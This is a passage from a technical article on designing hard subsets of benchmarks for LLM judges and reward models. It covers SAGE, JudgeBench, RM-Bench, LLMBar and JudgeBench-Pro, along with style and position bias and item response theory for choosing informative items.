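Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models gave about two effective votes on similar tasks. An extra judge can turn a unanimous item into a disputed one, but if its errors closely follow those of the others, it will seldom expose a mistake they all share.

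To find such mistakes, a builder needs labels from another source. A person reviewed all the decisions in the citation benchmark and confirmed the 870 that the six judges had agreed on. That is reassuring, but a reviewer who knows that six judges agree may be inclined to accept their verdict. Peng and colleagues had two groups of people independently label all 2,458 items, which took about 500 hours.

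Checking a random sample of the unanimous items takes far less work. If people label 300 of them without seeing the judges' verdicts and find no shared mistakes, the builder can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unanimous items contain one. A pool of 15,000 unanimous items could still contain up to 150 shared mistakes, about a tenth of the size of RubricEval's Hard subset.

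## Splitting by how close the answers are in quality

A split by disagreement depends on which judges were used. Benchmark builders can avoid this by controlling where the answers come from. A strong model and a weak one usually write answers of clearly different quality, so choosing between them is easy. Several answers from one model are usually much closer in quality, so choosing between them is hard. In practice, judges compare answers from different models to rank the models, and answers from the same model to pick the best one.

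To model how closeness affects accuracy, suppose a judge estimates the difference in quality between two answers with some random error and picks the answer that seems better. Judge A's error has a standard deviation of 1 unit and Judge B's has 2. If the true difference is d, A is right with probability Φ(d) and B with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If swapping the order of the answers produces a new, independent error, a judge that is right with probability p changes its choice with probability 2p(1 − p).

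| True difference | A is right | B is right | A changes its choice | B changes its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 93.3% | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

As the answers get closer in quality, A's lead in accuracy grows from about 7 points to 15, then shrinks to 2 when the answers are nearly equal and both judges are guessing. Fairly close pairs therefore distinguish the two judges best.

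Real judges follow the pattern loosely. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (2025) describes a test on pairs of scientific papers. When the papers' review scores were further apart, verdicts more often stayed the same after the order was swapped. The relation was statistically significant but weak.

### The same questions with two sets of answers

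Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SAGE on this idea, and describe it in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* It has 650 questions, taken from RewardBench 2 (a successor to RewardBench) and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Each question has two sets of six answers:

- In the Easy set, six models of very different ability wrote one answer each: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B, Claude 3 Haiku, and two small Llama models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters.
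- In the Hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

Since the questions are the same, any change in a judge's results between the sets must come from the answers. RubricEval's Easy and Hard subsets contain different criteria, so a change in results between them could also come from the criteria.

### Two measures that need no labels

SAGE has no reference labels, so Feng and colleagues measure how consistent a judge is rather than how often it is right. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts, and it may declare a tie. Let y(i, j) be its verdict when answer i comes first and answer j second, with 1 if it prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge always has y(i, j) = −y(j, i).

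The first measure, which they call intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs that fail this test:

instability = (number of pairs with y(i, j) ≠ −y(j, i)) / 15

The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make all 30 fit a single ranking:

ranking violation = minimum, over all possible rankings, of the number of verdicts that conflict with the ranking

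The ranking may include ties. Both measures are averaged over the 650 questions, and lower is better.

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three answers, X, Y and Z, in both orders, giving six verdicts. It prefers X to Y and Y to Z in both orders, but picks whichever of X and Z comes first. One of the three pairs is unstable, so instability is 0.33. Changing the single verdict for Z over X would make the ranking consistent, so the ranking violation is 1. If the judge instead prefers Z to X in both orders, instability is 0, but the preferences form a cycle. Breaking the cycle takes two verdict changes, so the ranking violation is 2.

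The two measures overlap heavily. No ranking can agree with both verdicts on an unstable pair, so each unstable pair adds at least 1 to the ranking violation. The ranking violation is therefore at least 15 times the instability. On Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an instability of 0.250, which implies a ranking violation of at least 3.75, and the published figure is 4.079. Unstable pairs account for at least about 89% of the violation on Hard for each of the 13 judges that Feng and colleagues tested. Circular preferences add little, so the results below use instability.

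### Checks that the Hard set is harder

Feng and colleagues checked whether the Hard answers are closer in quality by having a reward model score every answer. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the six scores by their mean, and this ratio was clearly lower on Hard. The check relies on a single reward model's scores, but that model was not one of the judges being tested.

They also timed 20 graduate-level researchers on a sample of 50 questions. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average in the Easy set and 10.4 in the Hard set. The researchers may have spent some of the extra time reading, if Gemini wrote longer answers than the small Llama models.

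The Hard set might also be difficult only because of how Gemini 2.5 Flash writes. To test this, Feng and colleagues made a second version with answers from Qwen3-235B. Instability barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.386, and the ranking violation went from 6.078 to 6.109. But the starting figures exactly match Qwen3-4B's, so the test apparently covers only that judge. It suggests that the difficulty doesn't depend on Gemini's style. It can't show whether Gemini judges have an advantage on Gemini's answers, which matters because the two most stable judges on Hard are both Gemini models.

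### Results for 13 judges

| Judge | Instability on Easy | Instability on Hard | Rank on Easy | Rank on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.388 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.415 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 7 | 8 |
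| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.467 | 8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.413 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 11 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 13 | 10 |

Every judge is less stable on Hard than on Easy, and average instability rises from about 0.15 to 0.41. The gap between the best and worst scores grows from 0.207 to 0.323, but the ratio of worst to best falls from 3.9 to 2.3. The simple model predicts a falling ratio, because every judge's instability approaches 0.5 as the answers become equal in quality. On Hard, GPT-4o mini is at that level and Llama 3.1 8B is above it, which can happen when a judge favours one position or declares a tie in only one of the two orders.

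Hard separates some pairs of judges better than Easy does, and others worse. Treating each question as a single yes-or-no observation gives a cautious standard error. Measured this way, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B grows from about 8 standard errors on Easy to about 12 on Hard, while the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku shrinks from about 10 to about 8.

The top three judges are the same on both sets. Qwen3-30B moves the most, ranking four places higher on Hard. Claude 3 Haiku rises three places and DeepSeek-V3 falls three. Eight judges score between 0.388 and 0.467 on Hard, so a small difference in score can move a judge several places.

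Haiku's rise comes partly from mathematics, where its instability is lower on Hard (0.292) than on Easy (0.367). This may be because Gemini 2.5 Flash often reached the same result in all six answers, so Haiku could call them equal in both orders. If so, Haiku improved because the choice was less meaningful, not because it judged better.

The middle ranks also depend on the prompt. In the main experiment, judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. When Feng and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, Qwen3-30B's instability on Hard rose from 0.413 to 0.649, moving it from sixth place to last. DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.467 to 0.349, moving it from eleventh to third. The two Gemini 2.5 models remained the top two.

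### Close pairs with a right answer

JudgeBench (2024) also takes both answers in a pair from one model, but one is correct and the other is wrong. Tan and colleagues decided against pairing answers from different models because a weak model's mistakes might be too easy to spot, a judge could choose by style instead of correctness, and a judge might favour answers from its own model.

Tan and colleagues took all the answers from GPT-4o and kept only the questions that it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Of 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, 347 passed this filter, and they used 11 from each of 14 subjects. The correct and incorrect answers in the finished benchmark average 562 and 561 tokens (word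 fragments), so favoring longer answers gives a judge little help.

The table shows the benchmark's four sections and the original scores of three judges, all using the same prompt and scored over both orders.

| Section | Source of questions | Pairs | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 50.7% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| Reasoning | LiveBench (logic puzzles and similar tasks) | 98 | 54.1% | 66.3% | 79.6% |
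| Mathematics | LiveBench (mainly competition problems) | 56 | 75.0% | 66.1% | 85.7% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 42 | 59.5% | 64.3% | 85.7% |
| All | | 350 | 56.6% | 64.3% | 75.4% |

In the main comparison of models with this prompt, Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest, at 33.1%. Five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) have since reported scores of up to 96.4% in *Reliability without Validity*, though with a single verdict per pair.

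Judges' scores differed much more on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, an older benchmark based on human preferences between chatbot answers. Five models scored between 69.0% and 79.5% on MT-Bench and between 33.1% and 64.3% on JudgeBench. To check that JudgeBench's 350 pairs were enough, Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge section from 154 pairs to 770, and the ranking of six judges stayed the same.

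It is unclear how much of JudgeBench's difficulty comes from the answers being close in quality, because it has no easy set with the same questions. The difficulty of the questions clearly matters too. When Tan and colleagues asked the models to solve the problems instead of judging answers to them, GPT-4o got 54.6% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6%, very close to their scores as judges. The scores matched less closely within sections, and all four models in this test were better at solving the coding problems than at judging solutions to them.

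Changing the model that wrote the answers had a much larger effect here than in SAGE's check. Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, putting it below GPT-4o, which fell from 56.6% to 53.9%. The other three judges, Claude 3 Haiku and two Llama models, also scored lower on the new pairs but stayed in the same order. The filter explains at least part of Sonnet's fall, because it selects questions that are difficult for the answering model. SAGE has no such filter, so its answering model may be affected less, but its check used only one Qwen judge, which is too few to confirm this.

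### When two answers are equally good

SAGE's Hard set may contain many pairs in which neither answer is better. A judge that changes its choice on such a pair does little harm, because someone who needs one good answer can use either. But the change counts against the judge as much as switching between a good answer and a bad one.

Human judgments suggest that many Hard pairs have no obvious winner. Feng and colleagues gave 50 questions to 20 graduate students, whose instability was 0.145 on Easy and 0.332 on Hard, about the same as Qwen3-235B's. The researchers take this as evidence that human labels are an unreliable standard. But different people saw the two orders of each pair, so the students' instability includes ordinary differences of opinion and isn't directly comparable with a single judge's.

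They defend their measures with a logical argument. If every verdict were right, all 30 would fit the true ranking of the answers. Correcting a judge's wrong verdicts would therefore produce a consistent set, so there must be at least as many wrong verdicts as the fewest changes that achieve consistency:

error rate ≥ ranking violation / 30

This means at least 13.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on Hard are wrong, and at least 29.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's. These minimums hold even when two answers are equally good, because judges may declare a tie. A tie is then the right verdict in both orders, and a judge that picks a winner in either order is wrong.

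The argument assumes that a true ranking exists. If one answer is more accurate and another is clearer, there may be no fact about which is better overall. Ties can also produce verdicts that no ranking fits. Suppose X is slightly better than Y, and Y slightly better than Z, by margins too small to notice, but X is noticeably better than Z. A sensible judge would call the first two pairs ties and prefer X to Z. *TrustJudge* (2025), which proposes a way to make judges more consistent, attributes circular preferences to ambiguous ties of this kind. The effect on SAGE's results is probably small, since nearly all of the ranking violation comes from unstable pairs.

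Judges often change their choice after a swap even when one answer is known to be wrong, so equal quality can't fully explain the instability. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small judges changed their choice on 32–50% of JudgeBench pairs after a swap, compared with 17–38% on MT-Bench. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping it changed 19 to 47, so the order caused the changes, not random variation. Across the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the median rate of changed choices was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. But two of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their choice less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A strong judge may find it easier to choose when one answer is correct than when the choice is a matter of taste, even if both answers come from the same model.

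Feng and colleagues also found that some of the instability on Hard is avoidable. When a judge first wrote a list of criteria for each question and then applied it to every pair, instability fell by 16.1%. They conclude that judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next.

### Consistent mistakes

A low score on either of SAGE's measures doesn't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that ranked every set of answers from worst to best would score zero, the best possible score, on both measures. So would a judge that always declared a tie or always preferred the longer answer. The lower bound on errors is exact for a judge that always picks the first answer. Its ranking violation is 15, and exactly half its verdicts are wrong if there are no true ties. For a bias toward a feature of the answer itself, such as its length, the bound can be zero even when the judge makes errors.

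The bound can't rank judges by itself either. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower minimum error rate than Llama 3.1 8B, but its actual error rate could still be higher. However, Feng and colleagues report that less stable judges tended to make more errors on two labeled benchmarks.

Another test of consistency ranks the judges differently. Feng and colleagues had each judge score the answers one at a time, then checked how often the judge preferred the higher-scoring answer in a direct comparison. On Hard, the two methods agreed 32.5% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most stable judge when the order of the answers is swapped, and 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, the least stable. Tied scores may account for part of the low agreement.

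Research on models that answer questions gives a clearer picture of how many errors a consistency check can miss. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, then varied them, for example by rewording the question or reordering the options. In 60% of the cases where a model's original answer was wrong, its answers across the variations were still highly consistent, and in 77.7% of those it gave the same wrong answer every time. The odds of an error were about eight times as high when the answers were inconsistent, but keeping only the consistent answers would have reduced the error rate by just a third. A consistency check may miss a different share of judges' errors, and measuring that share requires pairs with known correct verdicts, like those in JudgeBench.

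## Splitting by planted errors and misleading style

A builder can also make an item hard by giving the wrong answer a more attractive style than the right one. Style can accidentally make an item easier, too. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in RewardBench's mathematics items, the right answer often has its result in a box, while the wrong one has it after an "Answer" heading. A judge that has learned to prefer boxed results can choose correctly without checking any mathematics. RM-Bench, a later benchmark for reward models, deliberately controls style.

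### Nine comparisons for each question

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* from 1,327 questions on chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used automatic checks to find a right one and a wrong one. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people confirmed that the errors were there. In the safety items, the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

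The original answers are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. GPT-4o rewrote each of them as detailed plain text and then as a short summary. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
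| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the Hard ones. A judge's score on each part is its average accuracy over three cells. The questions and errors are the same throughout, so a difference between a judge's Easy and Hard scores must come from style.

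Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The right answer describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, and a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave it 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong without changing its style, but the score fell only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the right answer's.

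The difference in style is much larger for some subjects than for others. In chat, the formatted right answers average 423 tokens, about ten times the length of the short ones, while in code they are only about a third longer. The Normal comparisons are also imperfectly matched. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, which slightly biases a judge that favors longer answers toward the wrong ones.

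### What a score below 50% means

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of nearly 40 reward models in the original study, averaged 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on Hard.

A judge that guesses will score about 50% on all three parts. It will score well below that only if something leads it to choose the wrong answers more often than the right ones. A judge that ignored content and always chose the richer style would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, which gives the same 50% average as guessing.

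Most judges respond to both content and style. Let *c* be the strength of a judge's preference for right content and *b* the strength of its preference for richer style, each measured relative to the random error in its judgments. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution again, its expected accuracy is:

Easy: Φ(c + b)  Normal: Φ(c)  Hard: Φ(c − b)

The Skywork model's Easy and Hard scores imply a *c* of about 0.57 and a *b* of about 0.66. These values predict a Normal score of 72%, fairly close to the actual 74.7%. Correctness influences the model's choices, but on Hard, style influences them slightly more. The formula treats all questions alike, so it is only a rough guide.

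The Skywork model's overall Hard score of 46.6% also hides large differences between subjects. It scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so chat and safety together averaged about 64%. If each question counts as one observation, the overall score is only about two standard errors below guessing, but the mathematics score is about ten standard errors below. Style differs less in code than in chat, yet the model did badly in code, probably because it could barely recognise the errors. It averaged 54.5% over all the code comparisons, and when *c* is close to zero, even a weak preference for style decides the verdict.

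### Newer scores on RM-Bench

The best reward models no longer have this problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a series of models on 26 million selected preference pairs. The best of them, a "40M" version that also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scored 93.5% on Hard. *Skill-RM* (2026) reported an overall score of 91.5% for a prompted judge built on Qwen3.5-27B.

But newer models don't always do better on Hard. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained a reward model based on Qwen3-8B on about 40,500 preference pairs. It scored 43.0% on Hard, lower than the best model of 2024.

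| Reward model | Results from | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
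| 40M version of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge | 2026 | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% |

Hard separates similar models well. The two strongest models are 0.6 points apart on Easy, 1.9 on Normal and 7.0 on Hard. The two Qwen3 models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series are 1.6 points apart on Easy, 7.7 on Normal and 15.3 on Hard. However, the top scores on Hard are now approaching the ceiling, and likely label errors in RM-Bench may account for some of the remaining mistakes.

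SOLAR, by contrast, scored higher on Hard than on Easy. It seems to have rated plainer answers higher, which helps on Hard. Its Hard score was the highest of the original top 20, but it ranked only fourteenth on average, and its Normal score was seven points below the Skywork model's.

### LLMBar's Natural and Adversarial sets

An earlier benchmark, LLMBar, tests whether judges notice when an attractive answer hasn't followed the instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 419 pairs of answers. The 100 Natural pairs come from existing preference data. The researchers read each one and corrected or dropped it if neither answer was objectively better or the label was wrong.

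In most of the 319 Adversarial pairs, one answer responds well to the wrong instruction. For the largest group, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar but clearly different one. A weak model answered the first instruction, and a stronger source answered the second. The second answer was therefore often more polished, but it didn't do what the user had asked. For other groups, GPT-4 wrote either the altered instruction or an attractive but unhelpful answer, and the researchers wrote 46 pairs by hand.

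Next, four judges based on ChatGPT compared each candidate pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts. Zeng and colleagues discarded a pair if most of the verdicts were right, then checked and edited the remaining pairs by hand. This filter puts ChatGPT at a disadvantage when it is later tested on the same items.

To check whether the labels were clear, two of the researchers who had not curated the pairs independently judged a sample of 80. They agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 Adversarial pairs, so the Adversarial pairs were apparently no harder for people who knew what to look for.

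They were much harder for the judges of the time:

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on AI preferences | 68.0% | 31.1% |

Both reward models did better than guessing on Natural but worse than guessing on Adversarial, the same pattern as on RM-Bench. Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon barely reached 50% on Adversarial. On three older benchmarks, including MT-Bench, different judges had similar scores to one another.

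Some of GPT-4's difficulty came from a lack of guidance on what to prioritise. Adding a few general rules to the prompt, such as giving priority to whether an answer follows the instruction, raised its Adversarial score from 73.1% to 80.8%, but its Natural score by only two points. Also asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning lowered the Adversarial score to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that the explanations were often more biased towards the more attractive answer.

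### JudgeBench and its biased version

RM-Bench and LLMBar were built mainly around style and instruction-following. JudgeBench-Pro applies a similar idea to JudgeBench's pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. *BiasScope* (2026) describes how it was built from 620 JudgeBench pairs. A model wrote ten new versions of each wrong answer, designed to appeal to judges' biases while remaining wrong. Only the 1,341 pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both answer orders were kept. Human reviewers then removed 163 pairs in which the two answers gave the same result, leaving 1,178. The new wrong answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difficulty.

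Li and colleagues tested seven judges on both benchmarks. The table shows their position-consistent accuracy, which counts a judgment as correct only if it is right in both orders. The Pro scores were calculated from the published JudgeBench scores and the drops between the two sets.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Lead over next judge, JudgeBench (points) | Lead over next judge, Pro (points) |
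|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 71.4% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 63.1% | 13.3 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 34.5% | 1.9 | 18.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 15.6% | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 11.0% | 14.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.8% | 8.4% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% | 7.5% | | |

The ranking is the same on both sets, but on Pro, the harder set, the gaps between strong judges are wider and the gaps between weak ones are narrower. The two Claude models are almost level on JudgeBench and 19 points apart on Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 grows from 13 points to 29. Lower down, GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.3-70B shrinks from 14 points to 3.

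Pro's larger number of pairs doesn't fully explain this. If both sets had 350 pairs, the gap between the Claude models would still rise from about 0.5 standard errors to 5.9 on Pro, and the gap between GPT-4o and Llama would fall from 3.9 to 1.2. Pro's extra pairs also add less information than the same number of independent pairs would, because many are versions of the same original.

The bottom four judges score below the 25% expected from guessing at random each time. A strong preference for one position could cause that, but it can't explain all of GPT-4o's errors. Always choosing the same position would score 50% averaged over both orders, but GPT-4o averaged only about 23% on Pro's knowledge pairs, so it evidently tended to prefer the wrong answers.

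The ranking also depends on the measure. Averaged over both orders, Llama beat GPT-4o on Pro's knowledge pairs (32% to 23%) and reasoning pairs (38% to 22%), but GPT-4o was slightly ahead when a judge had to be right in both orders. Llama's choice depended more on the order of the answers, which kept its average closer to 50%. A judge that is consistently misled can have a lower average than one whose choices change with the order.

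The two benchmarks differ in the pairs they use as well as in the added bias. Li and colleagues' JudgeBench scores cover the 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, while Pro also draws on the 270 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse as a judge on its own pairs. If newer Claude models have similar trouble with them, part of the Claude judges' drop comes from the choice of pairs.

### Judging ability or resistance to one bias

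A Hard score on RM-Bench depends on *c* − *b*, so it can rise because a judge recognises right answers better or because style influences it less. Several researchers have raised it mainly in the second way. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, identified internal features of reward models that respond to Markdown formatting and switched them off during scoring, without retraining. Across six models, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods for reducing bias consistently raised Hard scores and lowered Easy ones.

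Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed how much each training pair counted, with the explicit aim of making a reward model do better on Hard and worse on Easy. In the AdaJudge study, a new way of combining evidence from an answer had the opposite effect on a small model, Phi-3.5-mini:

| Change to the reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
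| Gemma 2 9B, training pairs reweighted | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% | 66.9% → 66.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge added | 79.1% → 92.2% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 34.7% → 21.1% | 58.0% → 59.8% |

The Gemma model's score on Hard rose greatly, while the Phi model's fell sharply. On Normal, where styles are matched, the Gemma model scored slightly lower than before and the Phi model scored nearly six points higher. Normal therefore better measures how well a judge recognises right answers, and the gap between Easy and Hard shows how much style sways the judge.

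Resistance to style still matters in practice, especially when a reward model is used to train another model, which can learn to exploit its preferences. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models and found that those with higher Hard scores in chat produced models whose results depended less on style. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained models' performance on several other tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither correlation was statistically significant and the RM-Bench scores were Hard scores for mathematics and safety but Normal scores for code.

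Removing a preference for style also lowers accuracy when style is a useful clue. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the longer answer is preferred in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Suppose the better answer has the richer style in 60% of the pairs where styles differ. The reweighted Gemma model would then lose 14.0 points on those pairs and gain 14.2 on the other 40%, for a net loss of about 2.7 points. RM-Bench gives Easy and Hard equal weight, so its average does not show this loss.

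A judge that resists one kind of misleading answer may not resist others. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses RM-Bench Hard to test for conflict between style and quality, but tests separately for seven other biases, including those towards flattery, assertiveness and appeals to authority. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) plants five kinds of error in formal mathematical proofs. When judges evaluated proofs one at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% on errors accompanied by a justification in ordinary language, while Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a small specialised judge, scored 20%. On errors made by inserting Python code, Con-J-Qwen2-7B scored 94% and Claude 64%, so if a hard subset contained only one of these two kinds of error, the choice of kind would determine which judge came first.

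## Difficulty and discrimination are different properties

A hard item may not distinguish strong judges from weak ones. If a criterion is so vague that both get it right half the time, the item is hard, but a correct verdict on it is no evidence that the judge is good. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, therefore gives each item two numbers. Difficulty is the level of ability a judge needs to get the item right, and discrimination is how sharply the chance of a correct verdict rises with ability.

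### The two-parameter model

The simplest version with both numbers is the two-parameter model:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a judge gets the item right, θ is the judge's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a judge whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The scale has no natural unit, so researchers often set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. They then look for the values of θ, a and b that make the observed verdicts most likely. Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces the model to work by Lord in 1952.

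The table shows three invented items and two judges, with abilities of 0 and 2.

| Item | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Weaker judge is right | Stronger judge is right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% | 76 |
| Z | −2 | 2 | 98% | nearly 100% | 2 |

X and Y are equally difficult, but Y separates the two judges about three times as well. Z has the same discrimination as Y but hardly separates the two judges, because it is too easy for both. It would separate two much weaker judges, with abilities of −3 and −1, by the same 76 points.

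Item information combines the two properties. It measures how much one verdict on an item narrows down a judge's ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of a judge's estimated ability is about one divided by the square root of the total information. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, so an item is most informative about a judge that has a 50% chance of getting it right.

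Doubling an item's discrimination (a) quadruples its information where ability equals difficulty, but narrows the range of abilities over which the item is informative. For a judge two units above an item's difficulty, the information is 0.105 if a is 1, 0.071 if a is 2 and 0.001 if a is 5. The most discriminating item is therefore not always the best choice for a particular judge. *Optimal item discrimination and maximum information* derives the best value of a for each distance between ability and difficulty.

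### Allowing for guesses

The two-parameter model lets P fall to zero for a very weak judge. On a pair of answers, though, a judge that has no idea can still guess and be right half the time. *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (2022) shows how to add a guessing floor. Let s be the probability from the two-parameter model. The judge is right with probability s, and when it would otherwise fail, it still has a 50% chance from guessing:

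P = s + ½(1 − s) = ½ + ½s

Lucky guesses make right verdicts less informative, which moves the best accuracy above 50%. In general, information is the squared slope of P with respect to ability, divided by P(1 − P). With the floor, the slope is ½·a·s(1 − s), and P(1 − P) is ¼(1 + s)(1 − s). The information is therefore:

information = a²s²(1 − s) / (1 + s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s² + s − 1 = 0, so s = 0.618 and P = ½ + ½(0.618) = 0.809. A two-choice item is therefore most informative about a judge that gets such items right about 81% of the time. Its maximum information is only 36% of what it would be if guessing were impossible.

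| Judge's chance of being right | Information, as a share of the maximum with guessing |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 81% | 100% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 99% | 11% |

If discrimination is the same for every item, a benchmark builder needs about 1,100 items at 55% accuracy to learn as much about a judge as from 100 items at 81%. At 95% accuracy, the builder needs about 210. A subset so hard that judges score close to 50% therefore measures a judge less well than one that many people would call too easy.

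The 81% applies to each item, not to a subset's average. If a judge gets half the items in a subset right every time and the other half right 62% of the time, the subset averages 81% but provides only about a fifth of the maximum information. The most informative accuracy also depends on the format. With four answers to choose from, as in RewardBench 2, random guessing gets 25% and information peaks at about 68%.

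The formula with a fixed 50% floor cannot describe scores well below 50%, such as those of some reward models on RM-Bench Hard. Such scores are informative about a judge's bias.

### One scale for judges and items

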